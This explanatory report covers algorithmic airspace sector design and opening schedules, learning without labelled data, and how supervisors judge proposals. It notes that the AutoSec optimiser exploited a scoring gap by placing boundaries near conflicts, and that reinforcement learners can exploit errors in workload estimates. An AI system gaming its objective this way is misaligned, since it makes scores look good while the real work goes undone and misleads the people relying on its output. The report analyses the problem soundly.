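The score combines total task load, the spread of task load between sectors, how uneven the sectors' angles are, and how many pieces the boundaries cut the flights into. Total task load has a weight of 1, and the angles and flight pieces have 0.5 each. The weight on the spread starts at 3 and falls to 1.5 as the search goes on, because balancing the load conflicts with reducing it. The researchers chose these weights, and different ones would give different sectors.

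The table gives the results for noon to 20:00, converted to minutes of work per hour. The spread is the standard deviation across the four sectors.

| Layout | Total task load | Spread between sectors | Flight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sectors | 163 min | 7.8 min | 802 |
| Existing sectors after optimisation | 160 min | 0.5 min | 785 |
| Voronoi cells | 172 min | 10.8 min | 875 |
| Voronoi cells after optimisation | 160 min | 1.4 min | 774 |

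The sectors people designed were better than the raw Voronoi cells on every measure in the table. After optimisation, the two layouts had nearly the same total load, but the load was more evenly spread in the one that started from the existing sectors. Gerdes and colleagues put this down partly to the expert knowledge in the existing design. The existing design also had twice as many corners for the program to move. An even load over eight hours can still hide peaks, because one sector may be overloaded at 13:00 and quiet at 18:00.

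The search also exploited a gap in the scoring. From 04:00 to 12:00, optimising the Voronoi cells reduced every type of work except resolving conflicts, which rose from 2,082 seconds to 2,313. Gerdes and colleagues suspect that the program moved a boundary close to a conflict so that it counted towards the workload of the sectors on both sides, which evened out their loads. A rule keeping boundaries away from crossing points would prevent this, but AutoSec had none. DLR's earlier version had done something similar by giving quiet sectors extra handovers.

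AutoSec draws a new layout for each period, so it also needs a way to move from one to the next. If a boundary moves a long way at once, an aircraft that has just entered a new sector may go straight back to the previous controller. AutoSec therefore inserts two interim layouts, with each corner moved a third of the way in the first and two-thirds in the second. It optimises these too, which makes them less like simple intermediate steps. Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge that controllers would find the unoptimised versions easier to understand, but the workload scores would be worse.

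Other clustering methods work directly on a network. *Robust 3D dynamic airspace sectorization* takes a three-dimensional network weighted by traffic complexity, uses spectral clustering to divide it where the links are weak, and then smooths the boundaries. In its tests, the sectors were better balanced than current UK sectors and Voronoi designs.

### Hierarchical reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward based on the results. In sector design, an action might change part of a boundary, and the reward might depend on how well the new layout balances workload. Over many attempts, the program learns which changes tend to lead to good layouts.

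*A Multi-Scale Airspace Sectorization Framework Based on QTM and HDQN* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical method that uses two deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate how much total reward will follow from each available action. The top-level network divides the whole region into control areas, and the bottom-level network works on the sectors within them. The map is a mesh of triangles, each of which can split into four smaller ones, so the program can use large triangles for the broad layout and small ones for detail.

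The input is historical traffic, from which the program calculates monitoring, conflict and coordination workload for the mesh. The output is a two-dimensional sector layout. All the rewards in the tests were negative, so a figure closer to zero is better:

| Version | Time per cycle | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels, several mesh sizes | 6.7 s | −267,000 |
| Both levels, one mesh size | 14.1 s | −271,000 |
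| Local level only | – | −363,000 |
| Global level only | – | −492,000 |
| Both levels, several mesh sizes, prior knowledge | – | −159,000 |

Using several mesh sizes halved the time per cycle but barely changed the reward. Working at both levels helped more. Liu and colleagues also built prior knowledge into the starting layout and the reward function, among other places, which reduced the remaining penalty by about 40%. Much of the final quality therefore came from knowledge that people supplied before the program started learning.

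These rewards are hard to compare with the SMARTS or AutoSec results because they are in the units of the program's own scoring function. The time per cycle also differs from the time needed to produce a finished proposal. The potential advantage of reinforcement learning is that a trained network can respond to new traffic without repeating the whole search. But Liu and colleagues worked with historical traffic and leave forecasts to future research, so using that speed in operations is still some way off.

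### A schedule as a path through configurations

One way to compute an opening schedule is to draw a grid with a column for each time period and a point in each column for every available configuration. A line from one column to the next means either keeping the current configuration or changing to another. A complete schedule is a path from the first column to the last.

Each point has a penalty for traffic or workload above the limit, and each change can have its own penalty. The best schedule is the path with the lowest total penalty. Flener and Pearson treat the penalty for changes as a basic difference between planning configurations and designing a fixed set of sectors. Without this penalty, a program may change the sectors every few minutes to avoid a tiny amount of overload.

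Take two designs from the six-block example over four half-hour periods, with invented figures for the minutes of workload above the limit in each:

| Configuration | 13:00 | 13:30 | 14:00 | 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ABD and CEF | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Keeping ABC and DEF open throughout has a total cost of 4, all from overload. Switching to ABD and CEF at 13:30 and back at 14:00 removes the overload but requires two changes. Switching is better if the transition cost is 1 per change, for a total of 2, but worse if it is 3, for a total of 6. Somebody has to choose the transition cost, which determines how much overload the controllers accept to avoid a change.

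SMARTS limits configuration changes with rules instead of a penalty. *A robust optimization approach for dynamic airspace configuration* (Lui, Lulli and colleagues, 2025) minimises the total traffic above capacity, subject to two main restrictions. A configuration must stay open for a minimum time, and it can change only to one that keeps at least half of the current sectors and has at most three more or three fewer. Configurations of up to four sectors can change freely among themselves.

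A rule that limits changes can produce a different schedule from a penalty on each change. Suppose each configuration in the example must stay open for at least two periods, but changes carry no penalty. The best schedule starts with ABD and CEF and switches to ABC and DEF at 14:00, with a total overload of 3. This saves one minute compared with never changing, and a penalty of 3 per change would have prevented the switch. A proposal under the SMARTS rules may also include a change that brings very little benefit, so a supervisor needs to see how much each change saves.

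Lui and colleagues tested the method on the Madrid centre's 105,854 flights from August 2024. They planned in five-minute steps from 06:00 to midnight, with 285 configurations to choose from at each step. This gave about 17.5 million possible transitions between consecutive steps, and the rules removed 94% of them. Planning an 18-hour day took about 20 seconds on average, including 8.5 seconds for the search. That is fast enough to recalculate the schedule whenever the forecast changes.

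The computed schedules did not always have fewer changes than the real ones. On 3 August, one of the three days with the most delay from control restrictions, the centre made 22 changes and every version of the computed schedule had more. On the other two days, 17 and 24 August, the centre made 24 and 27 changes, and all but one version of the computed schedules had fewer. Lui and colleagues could not compare the overload because their catalogue of sectors differed from the one in use. The software can plan a day quickly, but the test did not establish whether its plans are better than the supervisors'.

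The cost function also weights all excess traffic equally. Ten aircraft above capacity in one sector get the same penalty as one extra aircraft in each of ten sectors, though the single large overload would probably need restrictions and the ten small ones might not. Lui and colleagues suggest giving large overloads a disproportionately higher penalty.

### Allowing for uncertain demand

A schedule that exactly fits the forecast may fail if a few more aircraft arrive than expected. Robust optimisation looks for a schedule that performs well even when demand is higher than forecast. Assuming the worst in every period is usually too pessimistic, so Lui and colleagues use a parameter called Γ (gamma) to limit how many of the day's 216 time steps are assumed to have worst-case demand.

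For each configuration and time step, the researchers calculate the excess traffic under the forecast and again with demand up to 20% higher in each sector. The robust cost of a schedule is its total excess under the forecast plus the Γ largest increases in excess under the higher demand. Setting Γ to 0 means assuming the forecast is exactly right, and setting it to 216 means assuming demand is high all day. The program chooses the schedule with the lowest robust cost for the chosen Γ.

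On 3 August, the lowest robust cost was 2,341 with Γ = 0, 3,181 with Γ = 20 and 4,718 with Γ = 100. It reached 4,884 at Γ = 124 and rose no further. The program counts the entries expected in the next hour and repeats the count every five minutes, so a single surplus flight can appear in the total up to 12 times, and the costs should not be read as numbers of flights.

Lui and colleagues then simulated the same day many times, with high demand in randomly chosen time steps. When the total excess was below about 3,500, the schedule made for the exact forecast did slightly better. Above that, the fully robust schedule was best. They recommend Γ = 20 as a compromise, since it performed nearly as well as the forecast-based schedule on easier days and gave some protection on harder ones.

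The right value of Γ probably depends on what could go wrong. Twenty steps cover 100 minutes, which might be enough for a few short surges. A line of storms that diverts traffic through the region for four hours would affect 48 steps. A flow manager who knows that storms are likely could reasonably ask for a higher Γ than one planning for a clear day.

Robust schedules also take longer to compute. The method solves the ordinary scheduling problem repeatedly, once for each different size of increase in the data. At 8.5 seconds per run, 100 sizes would take about 14 minutes and 1,000 would take more than two hours, unless the computer did several runs at once. The 20-second figure applies only to ordinary schedules. A supervisor who wants a robust schedule shortly before a change may need faster software or a plan prepared earlier.

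Lema-Esposto and colleagues report that, on the 2023 Madrid traffic, the whole SMARTS process balanced controllers' workload, made better use of capacity and produced configurations suitable for operations. They also introduce a local resilience indicator to monitor how robust the airspace is. Such an indicator can reveal a weakness, but it protects against overload only if a person or program changes the plan in response. Resilience measures are listed among the inputs to the SMARTS configuration step, alongside traffic scenarios and costs, so they may affect which plan the software proposes.

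### Which parts are learned

Most of the calculations that choose sectors and schedules are conventional optimisation, although developers describe many of these systems as AI. The table separates the optimisation from the parts that learn patterns from data.

| Task | Method | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding traffic flows in SMARTS | Clustering | Yes |
| Assembling sectors in SMARTS | Mixed-integer programming or a heuristic | No |
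| Scheduling configurations in SMARTS | Path search | No |
| Finding sector centres in AutoSec | Fuzzy clustering | Yes |
| Moving boundaries in AutoSec | Evolutionary search | No |
| Drawing sectors with deep Q-networks | Reinforcement learning | Yes |

AutoSec starts a new evolutionary search for each period. Its candidates improve during a search, which can look like learning, but it does not carry over any general knowledge of what makes a good sector. A deep Q-network keeps what it has learned in its parameters and can apply it to the next problem.

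Some systems combine the two approaches. Lui and colleagues describe work by Gianazza that uses neural networks to estimate the probability of different workload levels and a conventional tree search to combine the blocks. A bad proposal could then come from the learned estimate even if the search worked perfectly. The trained model in *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control in Autonomous Airspace* chooses the sector grid directly.

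The difference affects how people can check a proposal. With mixed-integer programming, an engineer can read the objective and constraints, change one and run the program again. If the solver finishes, it also proves that no other design scores better under those formulas. An engineer can inspect AutoSec's scoring just as easily, but its search provides no such proof, and separate runs can produce differently shaped sectors with almost the same score. The criteria a deep Q-network learns are spread across its parameters, so an engineer has to test its designs on many kinds of traffic and check separately that each one obeys the rules.

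## Training without labelled examples

A supervised model learns from examples, each labelled with the correct answer. Control centres have plenty of examples but very few labels. Their records include flight plans, radar tracks and the sectors open at each minute, so an engineer can reconstruct the traffic on almost any past afternoon. The records don't include the best sectors for that afternoon, because nobody worked them out.

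### Why the records contain so few answers

Supervisors choose a configuration for reasons besides traffic, so the configuration in use at the time is an obvious but imperfect label. Three sectors may have been open because only three qualified teams were on shift, or because the supervisor always groups the sectors that way. The records also cover only the option the supervisor chose. If two sectors stayed merged and the afternoon went smoothly, splitting them might have gone better, worse or the same.

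Overloads are the cases a model most needs to recognise, but they are rare because flow managers and supervisors work to prevent them. An hour in which staff prevented an overload looks like any ordinary hour in the records.

The existing data are also hard to share. For example, the data behind *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the labels or add their own. Pooling data would only partly help, because a good answer for one centre's sectors may not suit another centre with different sector shapes, routes and local procedures.

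The table lists six ways of training a model without proper labels. Each replaces the missing answer with something easier to obtain.

| Workaround | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past operations | Traffic in a sector | Sector status: merged, open or split | Workload level |
| Optimiser-made labels | Traffic in a region | The layout with the best score | A layout |
| Clustering | Flight tracks | Distance between tracks | Traffic flows |
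| Simulator | Simulated traffic | A written reward | A rule for choosing actions |
| Weak labels | Pairs of traffic scenes | Controllers' view of whether they are alike | Complexity levels |
| Inferred preferences | The options a person had | The option the person chose | Weights for an objective |

### Past splits and merges as labels

Supervisors tend to merge quiet sectors and split busy ones, so their decisions give some indication of workload. In *Learning Air Traffic Controller Workload from Past Sector Operations* (2017), David Gianazza uses these decisions to label a sector's workload as low when the sector is merged into a larger one, normal when it is open as it stands, and high when it is split between several teams. He discards mixed cases, such as a sector whose two halves have joined different neighbours. The labels are coarse, but every centre already has them in large numbers.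 Controllers' ratings are more detailed, but researchers usually collect them for only a few sectors in normal operation, so they rarely cover overloads.

Gianazza used two weeks of traffic from France's five control centres in October 2016. The model's six inputs were the sector's volume, the number of aircraft in it, the number due in the next 15 and 60 minutes, their average vertical speed, and the number of crossing paths at angles above 20 degrees. He trained several kinds of model on about 140,000 examples from the first week and tested them on the second. The best one, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, gave the right level 82.5% of the time. A neural network scored 81.9% and the simplest linear method 71.4%. Random guessing would score about 33%, because he had balanced the three levels.

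Most of the sectors appeared in both weeks, so this test did not show whether the model would work on a new sector. Gianazza (2017), in *Analysis of a Workload Model Learned from Past Sector Operations*, kept the training and test sectors separate, and accuracy fell to 76%. Some of the drop may come from a change in how he sampled the data. All the sectors were French, so accuracy could fall further in another country.

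The weak point was elementary sectors, which cannot be split and so can never have a "high" label. Any prediction of high workload there counts as wrong, even if the controllers were struggling. The model recognised 90% of the low cases in elementary sectors it had not seen before but only 51% of the normal ones. Its overall accuracy on them was still 82%, apparently because most of the cases were low. This gap is serious because a supervisor with an overloaded elementary sector can only restrict traffic and needs the warning early. Gianazza suggests creating artificial overload examples, or training a separate model on normal conditions to flag anything unusual.

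Staffing can make the labels wrong in any sector. Suppose sectors A and B are both busy but stay merged because no second team is available. The rule labels A and B "low" and the merged sector "normal", even though its controllers may be overloaded. A model trained on enough cases like this would learn to treat that traffic as acceptable.

Supervisors open sectors before traffic builds, which causes smaller errors in the labels. Gianazza took examples from each opening and from equally long periods before and after it. If a sector opens 15 minutes early and stays open for an hour, those 15 minutes, about 8% of the three hours of data, are labelled "normal" before the workload justifies it.

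The model may be learning about sectors as well as workload. In the sectors Gianazza examined, average vertical speed was about the same at all three workload levels, though climbing and descending aircraft almost certainly make a controller's job harder. He concludes that the model does not represent cognitive workload alone.

A model that predicts what supervisors will do can still be useful for forecasting which sectors will open. Gianazza reports that his earlier models produced much more realistic forecasts than the opening schedules flow managers had made. *Tactical Prediction of the Number of Control* describes a related tool for the Bordeaux centre. The tool's estimates of how many control positions to staff were close to those of operational experts. Such a tool could save flow managers time, but predicting supervisors' decisions accurately is not evidence that a model can find better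 ones.

### Cleaning up noisy decisions

Statistical filtering can remove some of the bad labels. Dalmau, Attia and Gawinowski (2023) tried this in *Modelling the Likelihood of Air Traffic Management Regulations due to Weather*, on a similar problem at 46 European airports. Using past decisions as labels, they trained a model to predict when operators would restrict traffic because of bad weather. Only 1.3% of the hourly observations had a restriction. Operators make these decisions hours ahead, so some restrictions were for storms that never came, and some bad weather arrived with no restriction in place.

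Dalmau and colleagues used a method called confident learning. It trains several copies of a model on different parts of the data and uses each copy to check the labels in the part it was not trained on. If the copy predicts a different label with high confidence, the method removes that observation. They also built in some known relationships, such as the rule that worse visibility should never make a restriction less likely.

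On unfiltered test data, the two changes together raised average precision by 0.01 to 0.08 at all 12 airports where restrictions were most common. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest. Scores were much higher on filtered test data (0.80 instead of 0.57 for Zurich), but a similar model had been used to remove cases that didn't match its predictions, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

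The method would probably help less with sector records. It assumes that every label of a given type has the same chance of being wrong. If a centre is short of staff every Friday evening, the labels from those evenings will all be wrong in the same way, and the filter may treat the error as a real pattern.

### Labels made by an optimiser

A program can also make its own labels by scoring every possible layout and recording the best one. Aditya Dhodapkar and colleagues did this in April 2026 for the sector predictor in *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control*. The predictor divides a square region, 100 nautical miles on each side, into a grid of one to five rows and one to five columns. That gives 25 possible grids, each with the same three altitude layers. The label for a snapshot of traffic is the grid that minimises an objective J:

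(R\*, C\*) = arg min J(R, C), with R and C from 1 to 5

R and C are the numbers of rows and columns. J combines how unevenly aircraft are spread between sectors, the number of handovers, and a penalty for pairs of aircraft at risk of conflict.

The traffic came from recordings distributed by the FAA for regions around five major US airports and five busy cruising corridors. The model takes 23 features of each snapshot as input, such as the number of aircraft, their average distance apart, their mix of altitudes and the time of day, but not the region's location. One classifier decides whether the region needs dividing at all, and a second chooses among the other 24 grids. Together, they matched the labelled grid 91.38% of the time. A single classifier for both steps scored 85.12%, and three other methods scored between 90.17% and 90.83%.

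Many of the mistakes were close to the right answer, such as choosing four rows instead of five. The first classifier identified 99.29% of the snapshots that needed dividing. A prediction takes less than a millisecond, so the software could recalculate the grid every few minutes.

#### What the 91.38% measures

The accuracy figure measures how often the model agrees with J. No controller judged whether the labelled grids were good sectors. Changing the objective can change which design is correct, as in the six-block example, so two models with different objectives could each score 91% against their own labels and still recommend different sectors for the same traffic.

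Some of the labelled grids would probably be awkward for controllers to work. Sectors in the finest grid are 20 nautical miles wide, which Dhodapkar and colleagues consider large enough for aircraft at cruising speed. An aircraft at 480 knots crosses that distance in two and a half minutes, half the five minutes in SKYbrary's rule of thumb for an efficient sector. The predictor's sectors are meant for a protocol in which aircraft coordinate their own entries, so short stays may matter less there, though they would matter a great deal to a human team.

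Three features supplied over 79% of the model's predictive gain: the number of aircraft, its square, and the same number sorted into three bands. The predictor therefore relies mostly on a traffic count, which is a weak guide to controllers' workload. The researchers' simulations also suggest that the count is not enough. A two-by-two grid produced the fewest near mid-air collisions with traffic recorded around New York's JFK airport, but the most with artificial traffic, 40 among 160 aircraft compared with 8 for a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. The researchers conclude that the safest grid depends on the geometry of the traffic as well as its density.

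#### Synthetic samples and unseen regions

In most of the raw snapshots, traffic was so light that the best grid was a single cell. The researchers therefore added artificial examples of the rarer grids using SMOTE, which creates a new example between two similar real ones with the same label. Of about 65,000 samples, 40,000 came from simulated replays of the recorded traffic and 25,000 from SMOTE. Even then, only 300 were labelled with the five-by-five grid.

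How far to trust the result depends on whether the synthetic examples were added before or after the data was split. In a sound test, researchers set aside the test data first and add synthetic examples only to the training data. Dhodapkar and colleagues describe adding the synthetic samples to reach the 65,000 examples, which they split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. This wording implies that they applied SMOTE before the split. If so, a random split would put about 3,750 synthetic examples in the test set of 9,750, and many of them would be blends of examples the model had trained on. Real test examples could also have close synthetic copies in the training data.

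Either effect would inflate the accuracy, though it is hard to say by how much. The researchers also report 91.1% from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is used once as the test set, but that figure would have the same problem if the folds came from the enlarged dataset. A test on real snapshots from days absent from the training data would settle the question. Dalmau and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping all observations from the same airport and date on the same side of their train-test split.

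Dhodapkar and colleagues argue that the model could work in new regions without retraining because its features contain no geographic information, but they report no results for a region left out of training. Gianazza's six measures contain no place names either, and his model still did worse on unfamiliar sectors.

Labels made by an optimiser are most useful when the search is too slow to run during operations. Engineers can run the search in advance on thousands of past days and train a fast model to imitate it. With only 25 grids, though, a program could score them all each time and get the exact answer. A fast model would be more useful in a larger problem, but good labels would also take more computation.

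### Grouping flights into flows

Clustering needs no labels because it only groups flights that resemble one another. According to CORDIS, SMARTS uses the traffic flows it finds this way to design its blocks and to help predict traffic. DLR leads this work and is also developing models to predict the profiles of individual sectors.

The user still has to decide what makes two tracks "similar". Basora, Morio and Mailhot (2017) built a system that offers two measures of the distance between tracks and compared the results on real flights in a French control centre's airspace. The choice matters because two aircraft can follow the same line on a map while one cruises at 37,000 feet and the other descends towards an airport. A measure that ignores altitude puts them in one flow, although the descending aircraft needs more instructions and may cross other traffic.

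Clustering has no right answer to check against. An engineer can measure how tight and well separated the clusters are, but a neat cluster may mean nothing to a controller. Clustering can also miss rare patterns. If storms push traffic onto unusual routes on three days in a month, the program may treat those flights as noise or attach them to the nearest ordinary flow. Sectors built around the result could fit the traffic badly on the days when controllers most need help.

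The flows also don't show where a boundary should go. In SMARTS, designers' criteria are a separate input to the block design. This separation limits the damage a poor cluster can do, because people can see the flows on a map and reject ones they don't recognise before any sectors exist.

### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning replaces labels with a reward, which someone has to write. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, set out the standard form for AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. At each step t the program observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ). It learns to maximise the expected total over H steps:

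E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)]

For an opening schedule, the state could be the forecast traffic and the sectors now open, and the action could be to keep or change those sectors. The reward could subtract one point for every minute of overload and a fixed number of points for every change. That fixed number would affect the schedule in the same way as the transition cost in the earlier scheduling example.

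A simulator lets the program make thousands of mistakes without endangering anyone, and it can produce the overloads that real records lack. In ASTRA, according to CORDIS, researchers generated artificial flight plans because air traffic data are scarce, and they could increase the traffic to create complex situations. Their program learns to propose flight changes that break up complex clusters of traffic.

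BlueSky is an open-source air traffic simulator that researchers can use for this kind of training. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) built seven standard training tasks on top of it, because research groups had been writing their own simulators and scenarios, which made their results hard to compare. The tasks include descending, avoiding obstacles and merging streams of traffic. They tried four learning algorithms, and none was best overall. These tasks are about guiding aircraft, so a sector designer would still have to write a suitable task and reward.

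Current simulations can also be very simple. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses an artificial sector with airways 20 nautical miles wide and simplified aircraft performance. Its training scenarios contain one or two aircraft. This is reasonable for studying a learning method, but a sector only becomes hard to work when it contains many more aircraft.

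A simulator can calculate where aircraft will go under a new sector layout, but the layout's quality depends largely on how hard controllers find it to work with. The reward therefore has to use one of the workload estimates described earlier, and a program that trains for millions of steps has many opportunities to exploit the estimate's errors. AutoSec's evolutionary search exploited such errors without any learning. Simulating the aircraft more accurately would not fix a reward that leaves out part of the controller's work.

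### Asking controllers easier questions

Controllers can supply labels, but their time is expensive and they often disagree about how complex a situation is. Weak supervision uses labels that are less precise but more consistent. For *Subjective Air Traffic Complexity Analysis Based on Weak Supervised Learning*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked four experienced Chinese controllers whether two radar images were similar in complexity, instead of asking them to score each image.

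The researchers took 420 images of one sector, one per minute from noon to 13:00 on seven days in December 2019. Each controller judged 2,500 pairs three times. The answers were consistent for 2,397 pairs (96%), and the researchers dropped the rest. When the same controllers rated each image from 1 to 4, they agreed much less with one another and with their own earlier ratings.

Some of that difference probably comes from the number of options, since two people choosing between "similar" and "different" will agree by chance more often than two people choosing among four levels. The dropped pairs may also have been the borderline cases where a model most needs help.

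The program then learned how much weight to give each of 23 complexity measures. In the simpler version, the squared distance between scenes x and y is:

d² = a₁(x₁ − y₁)² + a₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + a₂₃(x₂₃ − y₂₃)²

The program sets the weights a₁ to a₂₃ to bring similar scenes close together while keeping different scenes apart. Aircraft density, variation in speed, disorder in headings, converging traffic and horizontal conflicts were among the most important measures. Clustering the scenes with these distances gave four levels of complexity, and one standard score of cluster separation was about 32% better than with unweighted distances.

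A better clustering score doesn't mean that controllers would agree with the levels. The similarity labels don't show how to order the levels, because a controller who calls two scenes different has not said which is harder. Zhang and colleagues ordered them using the average traffic in each. They used data from only one hour of the day in one sector and left tests in other sectors to future work.

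Semi-supervised learning uses unlabelled scenes to supplement a small set of labelled ones. A model trains on the scenes controllers have rated, labels some of the remaining scenes itself, and trains again on the larger set. This works well if the model's early labels are good. If it at first underrates a certain kind of crossing traffic, it will add more wrongly labelled examples of that traffic to the training set and become more confident in the mistake.

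### Inferring preferences from choices

Controllers and supervisors may find it easier to choose a good layout than to explain their criteria. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain their choices. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest it as one way to replace the weights they had set by intuition in their aircraft coordination system. Mussi and colleagues list it among AI4REALNET's research directions. For sector design it is still mostly an idea, but the SMARTS scoring formula shows how it could work.

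In that formula, α is the weight on the least busy sector's workload and 1 − α is the weight on traffic kept inside sectors. A designer who chooses ABC and DEF over ABD and CEF in the six-block example behaves as if α were below about 0.82. Suppose the same designer later accepts a layout that gives the least busy sector four more minutes of work but keeps six fewer flights inside sectors. That choice makes sense only if 4α is greater than 6(1 − α), which means α must be above 0.6. Together, the two choices put α between 0.6 and about 0.82.

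The calculation assumes that the formula covers everything the designer cared about. But the first choice may have had nothing to do with balance or handovers. Perhaps ABD would have needed a controller qualified on all three blocks, and nobody was. The program would still adjust α to fit the choice and then apply the wrong value to other sectors.

People are also inconsistent, and different supervisors may have different priorities. If a third choice implied an α above 0.9, no single value would fit all three. The program could treat one choice as a mistake, estimate a separate α for each person, or add another term to the formula. It may not be possible to tell which is right from the choices alone, and asking the person why they chose a layout is often a quicker way to find out.

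### Why logged overrides mislead

Once a centre starts using the software, it can log every proposal that a supervisor accepts, changes or rejects. These decisions could serve as labels, made by qualified people in real traffic without extra work, but they depend on more than the quality of the proposal.

A supervisor may reject a good split because the spare controller is due a break, or accept a poor one because the phone is ringing and the current sectors are filling up. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are poor, and a busy supervisor checks 50 of the 100 properly and accepts the rest unread. If the poor proposals are spread evenly, the log will show 80 acceptances, 20 of them poor. A model trained on this log could not distinguish those 20 from the other 60.

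Later outcomes can't fully correct errors in the log of supervisors' decisions. Nobody finds out how a rejected proposal would have worked. When a supervisor accepts a poor one, controllers may work harder to keep traffic moving, so the hour may look normal. The airport restrictions that Dalmau and colleagues studied are perhaps the closest real evidence of this problem, because some were imposed unnecessarily and others were not imposed when they were needed.

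The software's choice of proposals also determines which layouts get labelled. Suppose the software offers layout X 900 times and layout Y 100 times. Supervisors accept X 80% of the time and Y 95% of the time, so they prefer Y. The log then contains 720 accepted examples of X and only 95 of Y. If a model is trained to imitate accepted proposals, X will make up 88% of its examples and it will learn to propose X.

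If the new version always offers its most likely answer, it will never offer Y. The next log will contain only decisions about X, with an acceptance rate of 80% and no evidence that supervisors would have preferred something else. Each round of training will then appear to confirm the last. Gianazza's labels could develop the same problem, because once supervisors follow a tool trained on past splits, the new records will partly reflect the tool's advice.

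Using acceptance rates instead of counts would solve the simplest version of this problem, but only while supervisors still see enough of Y to judge it. A centre could occasionally show a sound alternative alongside the preferred proposal and record both. It could also log the staffing, the time available and the reason for each override, so that engineers can tell whether the design or the circumstances led to it. Labels would be most reliable if controllers who had no part in the original decision reviewed a random sample of proposals in simulation, including rejected ones, without knowing which the software had favoured.

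## Showing controllers the trade-offs

### What a supervisor needs to see

Software can produce an opening schedule in seconds, but a supervisor cannot judge it from a map of the new sectors alone. The other information the supervisor needs may be hard to gather. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, draws on a workshop with power, railway and air traffic operators, including Portugal's NAV. It describes supervisors deciding when to split and merge sectors using information scattered across several platforms, with no integrated tool to help. Some European centres, however, do have configuration tools.

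A display for judging a proposal should cover six things:

- **Load:** the predicted workload of each sector through the whole period, next to its limit, because an average can hide a peak.
- **Handovers:** the number of aircraft crossing each boundary, since one very busy border is harder on its two teams than the same total spread over four.
- **Staff:** how many teams the proposal needs, and whether enough qualified controllers are free at that time.
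- **Delay:** the total, the number of flights and the longest single delay. Ninety minutes could mean two minutes for each of 45 flights or an hour and a half for one.
- **Change:** which blocks move to another team, and how many aircraft will be in them at the time.
- **Uncertainty:** a range for each forecast figure. The number of blocks that move is exact, while load and delay may be well off.

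The display should include the present layout as an option, so that controllers can compare all of these figures with leaving the sectors as they are. It should also give a deadline. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide" for power grids, which is the moment an action must take effect minus the time it takes to carry out. If a sector has to be open by 14:00 and the new team needs 15 minutes for checks and a briefing, the supervisor has until 13:45 to decide.

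Even a full set of figures covers only what the designers thought to measure. In *User Involvement in the Design of ML-Infused Systems*, Karahasanović, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) showed computed sector configurations to three experienced supervisors and flow managers from the Italian provider ENAV. The prototype displayed entry counts and occupancy beside an animation of the traffic. The participants found the sector shapes workable, but all three objected when traffic ran too close to a border. Earlier workshops and a literature review had not identified keeping traffic away from borders as an important objective. The animation probably helped the participants notice the problem, since entry counts and occupancy don't show where aircraft are within a sector.

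### One recommendation, a ranked list or a few different options

The simplest display shows one proposal for the supervisor to accept or reject. It is quick to read but doesn't show the trade-offs behind the proposal. For example, the supervisor couldn't tell if another sector plan would have slightly more workload but half the handovers.

A ranked list shows controllers several designs to choose from. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes such a list for electricity grid operators, who can test each candidate in a simulation before choosing. However, the top entries may be almost the same. In a region with 50 blocks, the second-best design could be the best one with one small block moved, and the next eight could be similar variations.

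The third approach is to show a few options that differ in a way the supervisor cares about. These usually come from the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. In the six-block example, two designs stayed within the workload limit. The ABC and DEF design has fewer handovers, while the ABD and CEF design has more evenly balanced block workloads, so both are on the front if those are the objectives.

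Which designs are on the Pareto front depends on the objectives. If the objectives are peak workload and handovers, the design with sectors ABC and DEF is better on both than the design with ABD and CEF, so only the first is on the front. If ABD and CEF are the sectors open now, and the size of the change is a third objective, the second design is also on the front because keeping it requires no change. A display that labels designs "Pareto-optimal" therefore needs to list the objectives used.

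More options do not always help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice. A panel of specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

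| Advice | Decisions that were optimal | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The single recommendations were often poor, but physicians tended to change those to a similar, better treatment. Some physicians who saw several options found it frustrating to get conflicting suggestions with similar confidence.

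This result is a good reason not to assume that a choice of sectors is always better than one proposal. But the options to consider were the treatments with the lowest predicted risk, so they were more like a short ranked list than a set chosen to differ from one another. The result also depended on being able to make small adjustments. An airspace designer can do this by moving one block, but a supervisor choosing among approved configurations may have no similar alternative.

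### What a single score hides

To recommend one option, a program usually has to combine its objectives into a single score. Suppose it adds one penalty point for each minute of flight delay and five for each minute of controller overload. It will then recommend a plan that adds a minute of overload if that saves six minutes of delay. Passengers and airlines benefit, while controllers do the extra work. A supervisor who sees only that one plan scored 79 and another 83 can't tell that someone judged this exchange fair, and so can't disagree with that judgement.

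People who do the job may not agree on the weights either. Karahasanović and colleagues produced configurations using different weights and asked the three ENAV participants to score them. For some configurations and traffic, the participants preferred widely different weights. The researchers suggest showing such cases to the whole group so that its members can discuss why their preferences differ. That seems better than averaging the scores, which could produce a compromise that none of them wanted.

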